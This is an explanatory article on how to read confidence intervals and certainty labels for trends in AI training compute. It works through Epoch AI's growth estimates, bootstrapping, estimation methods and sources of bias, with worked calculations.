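# Confidence intervals and certainty labels for trends in AI compute and performance

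## What a trend estimate and its interval say

A trend estimate is a growth rate fitted to dated observations, such as the sizes of AI models by release date. Researchers publish trend estimates for the computing power used to train AI models, the price of chips, the length of tasks that models can complete, and test scores. Others use these estimates in forecasts, budgets and policy. Researchers express the uncertainty in many of these estimates with a range of numbers, most often a confidence interval, with a word such as "Confident" or "Likely", or with both.

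Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI models and hardware, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and a frontier model is one that was among the five largest by training compute when it was released. The November 5, 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard still listed 5× a year, along with total growth of about 10,000-fold since 2020.

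### Constant growth as a straight line

A quantity that grows 5× a year multiplies by the same factor every year, so on an ordinary chart its curve gets steeper and steeper. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. On a logarithmic scale each year therefore adds the same amount, and the curve becomes a straight line. Analysts take the logarithm of each model's training compute, plot it against the release date and look for the line that lies closest to the points:

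log₁₀ C(t) = a + b × t

C(t) is training compute at time t, with t in years; a sets the level at the start, and b is the slope. Statisticians call this a log-linear fit. It assumes a constant growth rate, and the usual ways of expressing that rate are all restatements of b:

- growth factor per year: g = 10^b
- orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) per year: b = log₁₀ g
- doubling time in months: 12 × log₁₀ 2 / b, or about 3.61 / b

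Growth of 5x a year (g = 5) is a slope of 0.70 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or a doubling time of 5.2 months. The dashboard also prints the figure in these two forms. The 10,000-fold increase is four OOM, which takes 5.7 years at that rate.

Converting an interval means converting each end. The table converts the 4× to 6× interval and a much wider one from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of training compute. The wider interval covers "notable" models (highly cited, record-setting, historically important or widely used) from February 2022 to May 2024 only.

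| Trend | Point | Growth per year | OOM per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier language models since 2020 | Lower end | 4× | 0.60 | 6.0 months |
| | Estimate | 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| | Upper end | 6× | 0.78 | 4.6 months |
| Notable models, 2022–2024 | Lower end | 1.5× | 0.18 | 20.5 months |
| | Estimate | 4.4× | 0.64 | 5.6 months |
| | Upper end | 11.8× | 1.07 | 3.4 months |

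The ends swap places in the last column because faster growth means a shorter doubling time. An interval that is symmetric in growth factor is also not symmetric in doubling time. Growth factors of 4× and 6× are equally far from the estimate of 5×, but their doubling times are 0.8 months longer and 0.5 months shorter than the estimate's. The wide interval is lopsided even in growth factor, extending 2.9 below the estimate and 7.4 above it. A reader who took the midpoint of 1.5× and 11.8× would get 6.7× instead of 4.4×.

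All of these versions are correct. Chatfield (1998) points out in *Prediction Intervals* that an interval computed in logarithms keeps its stated probability when the analyst converts both ends back to the original units, though it generally becomes asymmetric. He was writing about forecasts, but the same holds for a growth rate. Trends are fitted on the logarithmic scale, so an interval usually looks most symmetric there. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, an analysis of 42 frontier language models, gives 4.8× a year with a 90% interval of 4.1× to 5.6×. That is 0.68 OOM a year, with 0.07 on either side. Rounded to whole numbers, it is the familiar 5× with an interval of 4× to 6×, which looks symmetric as a growth factor because of the rounding.

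### What "90%" means

The "90%" in a 90% confidence interval describes the method used to produce the interval. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in the 1930s, and *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) restates the definition: a procedure yields 90% confidence intervals if, over repeated samples, 90% of the intervals it produces contain the true value, whatever that value is. For the trend in training compute, repeated sampling would mean rerunning history many times, with the same underlying growth producing a different set of frontier models each time. If an analyst computed an interval from each set, 90% of those intervals would contain the true growth rate. The theory does not assign a probability to the one interval that was actually published, 4× to 6×, which either contains the true rate or doesn't.

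A procedure can produce intervals that contain the true value 50% of the time without each interval having a 50% chance of containing it. Morey and colleagues show this with a deliberately silly procedure that takes two measurements of a quantity. If the first is larger than the second, the procedure gives an interval containing every number; otherwise it gives an empty one. Over many repetitions it captures the true value half the time, so it is a valid 50% procedure, but anyone looking at a particular interval can tell whether it contains the true value. The distinction matters much less for an ordinary straight-line fit. An analyst who starts with no preference for one slope over another, and then directly computes a probability range for the slope, gets the same range as the standard confidence interval.

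The printed "90%" holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct, including those about how the data were obtained, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They also note that it is often unclear which other data "might have been observed". That is a difficulty here because the 42 models are the ones that met the criteria and had a compute estimate, not a random draw from a larger stock of frontier models.

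Most readers want an interval that contains the true value with a stated probability. A 90% credible interval does so with 90% probability, given the data, a statistical model and a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value was before the data came in. Two analysts who start with different priors can therefore reach different intervals from the same data. Epoch AI gives 90% credible intervals for its estimates of how much computing power the leading AI developers use.

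A prediction interval gives a range for a future observation, such as the training compute of an unreleased model. Chatfield distinguishes prediction intervals from confidence intervals because a growth rate is a fixed unknown, while a future value is still undetermined at the time of the forecast. If the trend and the scatter around it continue as before, a 90% prediction interval should contain the new observation nine times in ten. It has to allow for both uncertainty about the trend line and the scatter of individual models around it. More data reduces the uncertainty about the line but not the scatter.

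A trend's growth rate can be estimated far more precisely than the training compute of a single model. Epoch AI fitted a line to 428 notable models released since 2010 and found that training compute grew 4.7× a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3× to 5.2×. But release date accounts for only 60% of the variance in the logarithm of training compute. In June 2025, Google DeepMind published FGN, a weather model that took about 10²² FLOP to train. Less than a month later, xAI released Grok 4, which took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 50,000 times as much. Both are in the data set. Across hundreds of models, deviations from the trend largely cancel out in the estimated slope, but a prediction of the next model's compute doesn't benefit from this averaging.

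A prediction interval depends directly on the errors following a normal distribution (the bell curve), while the estimate of the line is fairly robust in a large sample even when they do not, as the University of Texas at Austin's *USING STATISTICS* explains.

### Two common misreadings

People often misread confidence intervals, even when they have training. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians. Common mistakes were to treat a confidence interval as a probability range around the true value or as a forecast of future results.

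The interval "4× to 6×" a year gives the uncertainty in the slope of a line fitted through dozens of models, so growth from one model to the next can fall outside it. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and 2.1 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5 (February 2025). That is tenfold growth in just under two years, or about 3.2× a year, which is below the interval but is not on its own evidence against a trend of 5× a year.

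There is also no guarantee that 90% of later estimates of the same growth rate will fall inside the interval, because each later estimate has its own error in addition to the error in the first. Greenland and colleagues calculate that, in the ideal case of two independent, unbiased studies with equal standard errors, a 95% interval from the first contains the second study's estimate 83% of the time. The same calculation gives about 76% for a 90% interval. Successive versions of a dashboard are not independent because they share most of their data, so they will agree more often than this, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the figure is right than agreement between independent studies would be.

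### How a bootstrap makes an interval

There is only one history of AI, so an analyst cannot repeat the sampling that a confidence interval refers to. The bootstrap simulates that repetition by resampling the data. With data on 42 models, for example, a computer picks one at random, records its release date and training compute, returns it to the pool, and repeats until it has 42 records. Some models will appear two or three times, and on average a little over a third will not appear at all. The computer then fits the trend line to this new set and records the slope. After 1,000 rounds, each drawing from the original 42 models, there are 1,000 slopes, and discarding the lowest 5% and the highest 5% leaves a 90% interval. If the result depends on a handful of models, the slopes will differ a lot between rounds and the interval will be wide.

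Epoch AI used 1,000 such rounds to compare growth curves in its 2024 analysis. For a separate breakdown of what drives the growth, it used 500 rounds and reported a median of 4.17× a year, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 3.74× and 4.62×. The range between those percentiles holds 80% of the slopes, so it is narrower than a 90% interval from the same rounds would be. The main alternative to resampling is to calculate the slope's standard error with a formula.

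The bootstrap is especially useful for quantities that depend on several trends at once. Epoch AI used it to estimate when training runs might stop getting longer, on the argument that runs beyond roughly nine months are not worthwhile. It drew one value at random from the bootstrapped trend in training time and one from its simulated estimates of the longest worthwhile run, calculated when the two would meet, and repeated this many times. The median date was May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

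Redrawing assumes that the observations are independent of one another. Chatfield warns that redrawing single observations at random makes no sense for an ordinary time series, where each value depends on the one before. The method is easier to defend for AI models because they are separate projects, but two models that one company trained on the same machines are hardly independent.

### Four sources of error

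A stated growth rate can be wrong for four different reasons, and a standard confidence interval usually accounts for only one of them, the sampling of data points.

The first source of error is the data points. Epoch's training compute figures are estimates, and Epoch AI says that its fit to notable models assumes they are unbiased and that noise in them does not substantially invalidate the findings. Errors that vary at random from model to model add to the scatter, so the interval reflects some of this error. It does not reflect a bias shared by all the estimates. If every estimate were double the true value, the line would shift upward and its slope would stay the same. A bias that changes over time would also distort the slope. Suppose the estimates were right in 2020 and drifted steadily until, five years later, they were half the true values. True growth of 5.7× a year would then look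 like 5×, and a bootstrap could not detect the error, because it resamples the same faulty estimates.

Sampling error arises because the data hold a limited number of models, and a different set would have given a somewhat different slope. It shrinks with more models and a longer period. For notable models from 2010 to May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.1× a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. Restricting the data to the last 27 months of that period widened the interval to the 1.5× to 11.8× in the table above.

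A trend estimate also depends on its specification, meaning the complete set of choices about which models, dates, curve and fitting method to use. In the same 2024 work, Epoch AI defined frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute at release and found growth of 5.3× a year since 2010 (90% interval 4.9× to 5.7×). Its earlier definition, which picked out models well above the average of a two-year window, would have given 3.7× (3.4× to 4.0×) on the current data. The two intervals do not overlap. Each accounts for sampling variation under its own definition but not for the choice of definition.

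Finally, what drives a trend can change after the data end. About a third of the growth in frontier training compute has come from longer training runs, according to Epoch AI, and runs much longer than a year look unlikely under current conditions. For models with a known training time, Epoch AI also calculated how much compute their hardware could have supplied in exactly one year of training. That quantity grew 3.2× a year, well below 4.1×, the lower end of the interval for the actual trend. So an interval that is sound for the years since 2020 could still mislead someone planning for 2030.

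Forecasters in other fields have measured the effect of such omissions. In *Prediction intervals too narrow* (Hyndsight, 2014), the statistician Rob Hyndman lists four sources of uncertainty: the random error term, the parameter estimates, the choice of model and the continuation of the historical process. He observes that prediction intervals for time series generally account for only the first. For one common family of forecasting models, intervals with a nominal 95% coverage contained between 71% and 87% of the values held back for testing. Chatfield describes a "statistician's comparison" of ten economic models for predicting the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. None of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Only about 20% of total predictive variance came from uncertainty about the future within the selected model, which is normally the only part that an analyst counts.

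## How uncertain each estimate of training compute is

Fitting a trend in training compute requires one number per model, and most of those numbers are estimates. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. One figure, for Inflection-2, came directly from the developer's announcement. Epoch AI estimated 24 others from published details, press reports or test scores, and gave no number for the remaining eight.

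Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines training compute as the operations needed to train the final version of a model, so experiments and abandoned runs don't count.

### Counting operations

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) credit Amodei and Hernandez (2018) with introducing the two main methods for estimating training compute: counting a model's operations and working from the chips that trained it.

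Counting starts from the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. For every token (a word or part of a word) that a language model processes, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

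training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. According to *Estimation*, a guide to Epoch AI's model database, Epoch prefers estimating compute from parameters and tokens when it has both numbers, because estimating it from the chips used usually requires more assumptions.

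The formula is still an approximation. For the original Transformer of 2017, with 213 million parameters and about 7.5 billion training tokens, it gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸. The formula's figure is higher because 62 million of the parameters are in lookup tables for words, which need almost no arithmetic. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the active ones.

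### Working from the chips

The other method multiplies what the hardware could have done by the share it actually did:

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for large training runs. Meta reported 1.72 million chip-hours for Llama 2-70B. At 40% utilization, this comes to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, only 8% below the count of operations. The agreement is partly luck, since assuming 30% would give 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP and 50% would give 9.7 × 10²³.

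Analysts nearly always have to assume a value for utilization. In November 2026, Epoch AI's database listed useful utilization for only 63 of its 3,731 models. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other models, but said they were uncertain. Marius Hobbhahn measured utilization on a single chip and got 30% to 75% for most types of model. Two types measured below 4%, probably because the software had miscounted the operations.

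ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows how much the assumptions matter. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip. It did not report the number format, the precision with which the chip stores and multiplies numbers. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, in which a V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second, and 30% utilization. With 86,400 seconds in a day:

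2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

| Changed assumption | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 8.1 × 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 chip-days | 9.7 × 10²¹ | 1.2× |
| 50% utilization | 1.4 × 10²² | 1.7× |
| 75% utilization | 2.0 × 10²² | 2.5× |
| Peak speed four times lower | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 0.25× |

The last row assumes a slower number format. Its factor of four is the one Epoch AI gives for the same kind of doubt about MedBERT, a medical model also trained on a V100. OpenAI's blog post doesn't state the number format, and this omission adds more uncertainty to the estimate than any plausible error in the chip-days.

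A compute estimate that multiplies several uncertain inputs is less certain than any one of them, but more certain than multiplying all the extremes suggests. For one OpenAI training run, Epoch AI estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and a duration of 90 to 165 days (both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile). Multiplying the two high ends gives 4.6 times as much chip-time as multiplying the two low ends. If the two errors are independent and roughly log-normal (the logarithm of each error follows a bell curve), the 90th percentile of chip-time is only about 3 times the 10th, because both inputs are unlikely to be far off in the same direction.

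### Inferring compute from test scores

When a developer publishes too little about a model for either method, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from benchmark scores, since models with more training compute tend to score higher. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute on each curve that matches the model's score and takes the median across benchmarks.

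Epoch AI tested the accuracy of training compute estimates by hiding models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1× to 5.0×. The largest published error was for DeepSeek-V2, which was estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true value was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Five of the seven published estimates were too high.

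That test may overstate the method's accuracy, because it could only use models from relatively open developers, and the method is meant for closed ones. The imputed estimate for GPT-4.5 in Epoch AI's list was 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's present estimate, 2.1 × 10²⁶, is more than three times as high. With the imputed figure, growth from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would have been about 1.8× a year instead of 3.2×.

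### Confident, Likely and Speculative

Epoch AI labels most entries in its database by how much it trusts the numbers. Each label stands for a 90% interval around the recorded value, and the interval for "Confident" extends a factor of 3 in each direction. If the errors are log-normal, 90% of them lie within 1.645 standard deviations of zero on the logarithmic scale, so the standard deviation for "Confident" is log₁₀ 3 / 1.645, or 0.29 orders of magnitude.

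| Label | 90% interval | Standard deviation (OOM) | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3× | 0.29 | Reported figures, or one modest assumption such as utilization |
| Likely | Within 10× | 0.61 | A further ambiguity, as with MedBERT's number format |
| Speculative | Within about 31× | 0.91 | Credible ranges for unreported inputs, as with GPT-4 |

The intervals extend this far in both directions, so the top of a Speculative interval is nearly 1,000 times the bottom. Epoch AI calls them confidence intervals, but they are closer to credible intervals because they come from staff judgment rather than repeated sampling. Staff look at which inputs are missing and judge how wrong the assumptions could be.

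MedBERT's developers trained it for one week on one V100, so the chip-time is clear. They did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialized matrix hardware, which leaves the compute estimate uncertain by a factor of four, too much for a "Confident" label. GPT-4's estimate is labeled "Speculative" because Epoch AI had to estimate the hardware and training time from secondhand reports. Other Speculative entries rest on leaks or on vague statements such as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points, according to Epoch AI's FAQ for the database.

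The categories are coarse. Taken literally, a factor of 31 either side of GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives a range from 6.8 × 10²³, less than Llama 2-70B, to 6.5 × 10²⁶, more than Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed in July 2026 as the largest known training run. Neither end is believable. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that GPT-4's training took 90 to 100 days, which implies a much narrower range. Epoch AI uses different labels in its list of the largest models, where it rates the GPT-4 estimate "low-precision", one step better than "speculative".

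A label can also make the compute figure look less certain than it is, because it reflects the least certain of three values: training compute, parameters and data set size. Usually, though, that is compute. Epoch AI's FAQ overstates the certainty of Confident records by describing them as accurate within a factor of 3, without adding that about one in ten should be further off under the 90% definition.

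Epoch AI's earlier documentation, the *Epoch Database Guide*, defined the labels by the kind of evidence. "Confident" meant that the sources had reported all the inputs, and "Speculative" meant that the estimate relied on several assumptions that could be wrong. Epoch AI redefined the labels as 90% intervals on June 19, 2024, according to its *Changelog*, so an older entry may carry a label that someone chose without a factor of 3 or 10 in mind. The intervals apply to single entries, not to labels on whole trends.

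### What random errors do to the growth rate

Even when the compute estimate for a single model could be off by a factor of 10, much of the error averages out in a trend fitted to many models. The fitted slope equals the slope that exact data would have given, plus the slope of a line fitted to the errors against release date. Errors unrelated to release date or to one another tend to cancel. They make the slope less certain but don't raise or lower it on average.

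Suppose that 40 models are spaced evenly over five years, that training compute really grows 5× a year, and that individual models scatter around the trend line with a standard deviation of 0.4 OOM. Estimation error adds to this scatter, and for Likely entries it raises the standard deviation to √(0.4² + 0.61²), or 0.73 OOM. The table gives, for each label, the 90% interval an analyst would typically get for the growth rate if every entry had that label.

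| Error in each estimate | Typical 90% interval for growth per year |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3× to 5.9× |
| All Confident | 4.1× to 6.1× |
| All Likely | 3.7× to 6.7× |
| All Speculative | 3.3× to 7.5× |

Entries labeled Confident are almost as good as exact values for estimating the growth trend, because the differences in training compute between models are larger than the errors in the estimates. Even 40 entries labeled Speculative are enough to show that growth is fast.

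### Errors that change over time

Errors that depend on the date do not cancel out. Estimates for recent models could well be wrong in a different way from estimates for older ones, because developers now disclose so little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they publish about their main models. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute used for the final training run. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero on all nine questions about compute, and Google and xAI each scored on one.

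None of the frontier developers disclosed their training compute. IBM put the cost of the final pretraining run of its Granite 3 8B model at $2 million, while Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. Wan and colleagues also found that developers were most secretive about the models that took the most compute, based on Epoch AI's estimates. AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Stanford University (2025) noted that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Five developers still gave the size of their training data, so compute can still be estimated for some open models by counting operations.

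The meaning of "training compute" has also shifted. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of data, as for post-training, which refines its behavior, so an estimate based on pretraining alone was about 1% too low. According to Epoch AI, new methods for training "reasoning" models made it worthwhile to use much more compute for post-training. If a developer uses equal amounts for both, an estimate that leaves out post-training is half the true value. It is also unclear whether a small model's total should include the compute of a larger model that generated its training data.

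If every estimate from the last two of the five years were half the true value, the growth rate fitted to the 40 models in the earlier example would fall from 5× to about 4.1× a year. With no other estimation error, the 90% interval would typically run from 3.5× to 4.9×, which excludes the true rate, and a bootstrap would not reveal the problem. With 400 models, the interval would still be centered on 4.1× but would be about a third as wide, so it would miss the true rate by more.

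If the recent estimates had been twice the true values, growth would have appeared to be 6.1× a year. Imputing compute from benchmark scores can cause overestimates because developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models assigns too much compute to a newer one. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which improve their scores by doing extra computation when they answer. But the GPT-4.5 figure was too low, so analysts can't assume that imputed figures are always too high.

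A steady drift in utilization would distort growth estimates less. If utilization rose from 30% to 50% over six years while analysts assumed it stayed constant, they would estimate growth of 5× a year when the true rate was 5.4×. Epoch AI looked for a trend in utilization among frontier models and found only weak evidence of one.

### Models with no number

A model without a compute estimate doesn't affect the fitted line and can't be sampled in the bootstrap. In November 2026, Epoch AI had training compute estimates for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database, or 38%. If the missing models were a random selection, leaving them out would only widen the interval.

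The models with missing compute estimates are not a random sample. All eight models without a figure on the mid-2025 list came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, among them o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the video generator Veo 3. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were below 10²⁵ FLOP but could not confidently rule out that they exceeded it. When the missing estimates are for the largest recent models, the trend line ends too low and growth looks slower than it was. If the frontier is defined by rank, for example as the five largest models, and one of those has no estimate, the sixth largest also takes its place in the data.

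Missing data on small models has the opposite effect. Epoch AI notes that models trained with less compute are less likely to count as notable or to have public documentation. If small models are missing more often in recent years than in earlier ones, the average compute for recent years will be overestimated, and so will the slope. This matters more for the trend in notable models than for the trend at the frontier.

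Imputing missing compute values keeps the largest models in the data but introduces the errors described above, while excluding those models biases the sample toward open developers. The database records how Epoch AI obtained each estimate, so an analyst can fit the trend with and without the imputed points. If the two growth rates differ a lot, there is a problem that neither confidence interval accounts for. A small difference is only partly reassuring, because both fits still omit models that have no compute estimate at all.

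## Fitting a growth rate and computing its interval

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for notable models is growth of 4.1× a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. It is based on 333 models released between 2010 and May 2024. Both the estimate and the interval come from standard calculations, and a reader can roughly reproduce the interval from the number of models, the number of years they cover and how widely they scatter around the fitted line.

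### The slope and its standard error

The usual method, least squares, picks the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between points and line as small as possible. If model i has release date tᵢ and yᵢ is the logarithm of its training compute, the slope is

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where t̄ and ȳ are the averages. Take four invented models released a year apart, with training compute of 10^22.0, 10^23.1, 10^23.2 and 10^24.3 FLOP. The top of the fraction comes to 3.5 and the bottom to 5, so the slope is 0.70 OOM a year, or growth of 5× a year. The oldest and newest models contribute 3.45 of the 3.5. The two in the middle hardly matter, because they lie close to the average date.

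The standard error of the slope measures how much it would typically vary from one sample to another:

SE(b) = σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here σ is the scatter, the standard deviation of the points around the line. Analysts estimate it by adding up the squared deviations from the line, dividing by n − 2 and taking the square root. They subtract two because the fit has already estimated two quantities from the data, the level and the slope. The invented models deviate from their line by −0.1, +0.3, −0.3 and +0.1 OOM, which gives a scatter of 0.32 OOM and a standard error of 0.14 OOM a year.

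If n release dates fall evenly across a window of T years, their variance is about T²/12, and the formula simplifies to

SE(b) ≈ σ√12 / (T√n)

In *Metrology and 1/f noise*, Vernotte and Lantz (2014) give the same result in another form for measurements at regular intervals. With a reasonably large sample, the 90% interval is the slope plus or minus 1.645 standard errors.

### Why a longer window helps more than extra points

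The standard error is inversely proportional to the window length T and to the square root of the number of models n. Doubling the window therefore halves the standard error, while doubling the number of models in the same window divides it by only about 1.4. Halving it by adding models would take four times as many.

A longer window gives a more precise growth rate because each model's error has less leverage on the slope. An error of a factor of 10 in one model's compute tilts the fitted line a lot if the data cover two years, but very little if they cover fourteen. A longer window also usually includes more models. If models appear at a steady rate, doubling the window doubles the number of models, and the standard error falls by a factor of 2.8.

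The fitted rate and its interval assume a constant growth rate. Epoch AI found signs that growth at the frontier slowed around 2018, and a line fitted across such a change gives a precise estimate of an average rate that may not describe growth either before or after the change.

### Checking the formula against the published interval

For the 333 models, T is 14.4 years. The scatter has to come from the appendix to Epoch AI's analysis, which lists a mean squared error of 3.27 for the simple exponential fit. Epoch AI obtained that figure by cross-validation, fitting the line to nine-tenths of the models, measuring the errors on the remaining tenth, and repeating until every model had been left out once. The scatter is the square root of the mean squared error, 1.81, but the appendix does not give the base of the logarithm. A typical model would lie a factor of 64 above or below the line if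 the base is 10, but only a factor of 6 if the logarithms are natural.

The published interval suggests that the scatter of 1.81 is in base-10 logarithms, or orders of magnitude (OOM). The standard error is then 1.81 × 3.46 / (14.4 × 18.2), or 0.024 OOM a year, and the 90% interval runs from 3.8× to 4.5×. Natural logarithms would give 4.0× to 4.3×, which is much narrower than the published interval.

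The share of variance that release date explains is a separate check on whether the errors are in base 10 or natural logarithms. With evenly spread dates, a scatter of 1.81 would mean that the trend explained about 67% of the variance if the scatter were in base 10, or 91% if it were in natural logarithms. Sevilla and colleagues measured 70% for the 98 models released since 2010 in their 2022 data set, and Epoch AI's later fit to 428 models gave 60%. Both figures are closer to 67%, so the errors are almost certainly in base 10.

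The published interval is still about a quarter wider than the formula's, probably mostly because the models are bunched toward the end of the period. The 2022 data had 20 models from 2010 to 2016 and 79 from 2016 to 2022. If the 333 models are split between the two halves of their window in the same proportions, their dates vary less than evenly spread dates would, and the formula's interval widens to 3.7×–4.6×, which matches the published one.

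The appendix text describes the ranges as 80% intervals, but most of the table headings label them as 90%. For this trend, 90% is the better reading, because an 80% interval calculated from the same data would be narrower than the one Epoch AI published.

### The interval from resampling

Epoch AI used bootstrapping instead of the formula. It resampled the 333 models 1,000 times, fitted a slope to each sample, and discarded the lowest and highest 5% of the slopes. The range that remains is a percentile interval.

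Resampling keeps each record's date and compute together, so the resamples preserve any bunching of dates. They also preserve unequal scatter, such as a wider spread of model sizes in recent years, which the simple formula ignores.

More rounds would reduce only the randomness of the resampling, not the uncertainty in the growth rate. That randomness is already small, since rerunning the procedure with 1,000 rounds would typically move each end of the interval by about 4% of the distance between that end and the estimate.

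Analysts can also add other kinds of error to the rounds. Sevilla and colleagues (2022) multiplied each compute figure in each round by a random number between ½ and 2, to allow for mistakes in the estimates. This widened their intervals by only about 1%, because the models' compute figures already scattered by more than a factor of 10. Strictly, the step counts some of the error twice, since the recorded figures already contain random mistakes.

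Resampling is also a good way to compare two trends that share data. Epoch AI used it to test whether growth in training compute matched the combined growth of chip speed, number of chips and training time. In each of 500 rounds, it fitted both trends to the same resampled set of models and recorded the difference in growth factor. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.4 to 0.7, which includes zero, so there was no evidence of a mismatch. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a cruder test because it doesn't account for errors the two trends share.

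### Short windows and few models

Epoch AI published two other fits that show how quickly precision disappears.

| Data | Growth per year (90% interval) | Doubling time in months (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 333 notable models, 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7× to 4.6×) | 5.9 (5.5 to 6.4) |
| Notable models, February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× (1.5× to 11.8×) | 5.6 (3.4 to 20.5) |
| Five flagship GPT models | 10.9× (4.0× to 62.6×) | 3.5 (2.0 to 6.0) |

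For the 27 months from February 2022, the central estimate is almost the same as the long-run one, and Epoch AI concluded that the earlier trend had held. But the interval, 1.5× to 11.8× a year, is also consistent with a sharp slowdown or a sharp acceleration. Over two years, compute would grow by a factor of 2.3 at the low end and 139 at the high end.

The interval is wide mainly because the window is short. Even if all 333 models had appeared in those 27 months, with the same scatter, the formula would give an interval of about 2.5× to 7.8×. Matching the precision of the full period would take about 13,600 models. The published interval is close to what the formula gives for 100 models.

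Resampling the five GPT models creates a different problem, because a resample can easily leave out the oldest or newest model, which matter most to the slope. The oldest is missing from a third of the rounds, and both are missing from 8%. Nearly 10% of the rounds contain only two different models, so the fitted trend is just the line joining them. These rounds strongly influence an interval that discards only 5% of the slopes at each end.

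The GPT interval is also lopsided on the logarithmic scale, where trend intervals usually look symmetric. Its upper end is 0.76 OOM above the estimate and its lower end is 0.44 OOM below. We would expect this if growth had been fastest among the early models, because rounds that draw mostly early models would produce very steep lines. Epoch AI called the trend "incredibly noisy", said that a curve with slowing growth would fit better, and preferred its estimate of 5.3× a year for a wider set of OpenAI's models.

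### 3.4 months or 5.6 months

The best-known early estimate had no interval. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez reported in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5× a year, which they rounded to "roughly a factor of 10". They aimed to estimate each system's compute to within a factor of 2 or 3, but they had only about 15 systems, chosen partly because they used a lot of compute for their time.

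In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated a much longer doubling time of 5.6 months, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2, using 98 models released since 2010. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months would multiply compute by about 200,000, while doubling every 5.6 months would multiply it by about 1,700.

Most of the difference comes from the period each analysis covered rather than from OpenAI's small sample. In their 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to OpenAI's period, from the image classifier AlexNet in September 2012 to the game-playing system AlphaZero in December 2017. This left 31 models, twice as many as OpenAI had, and the doubling time was 3.7 months, almost the same as OpenAI's.

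The 95% interval for those 31 models was 2.8 to 6.2 months. With half as many models and the same scatter, it would have been roughly 2.5 to 8 months. The systems OpenAI hand-picked may have had less scatter, but a 95% interval around its 3.4-month estimate could well have included the 5.6 months found later. OpenAI's estimate was reasonable given its data, but its readers had no way to see how uncertain it was.

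Another problem is that a single trend line can show slower growth than either part of the period it covers, as in the 2022 results. The doubling time was 5.7 months over the whole period but 4.5 months after December 2017, and it was also shorter than 5.7 months in the earlier part. The line for the earlier part ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, while the line for the later part begins at about 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower, so a single line through both has to be flatter than either.

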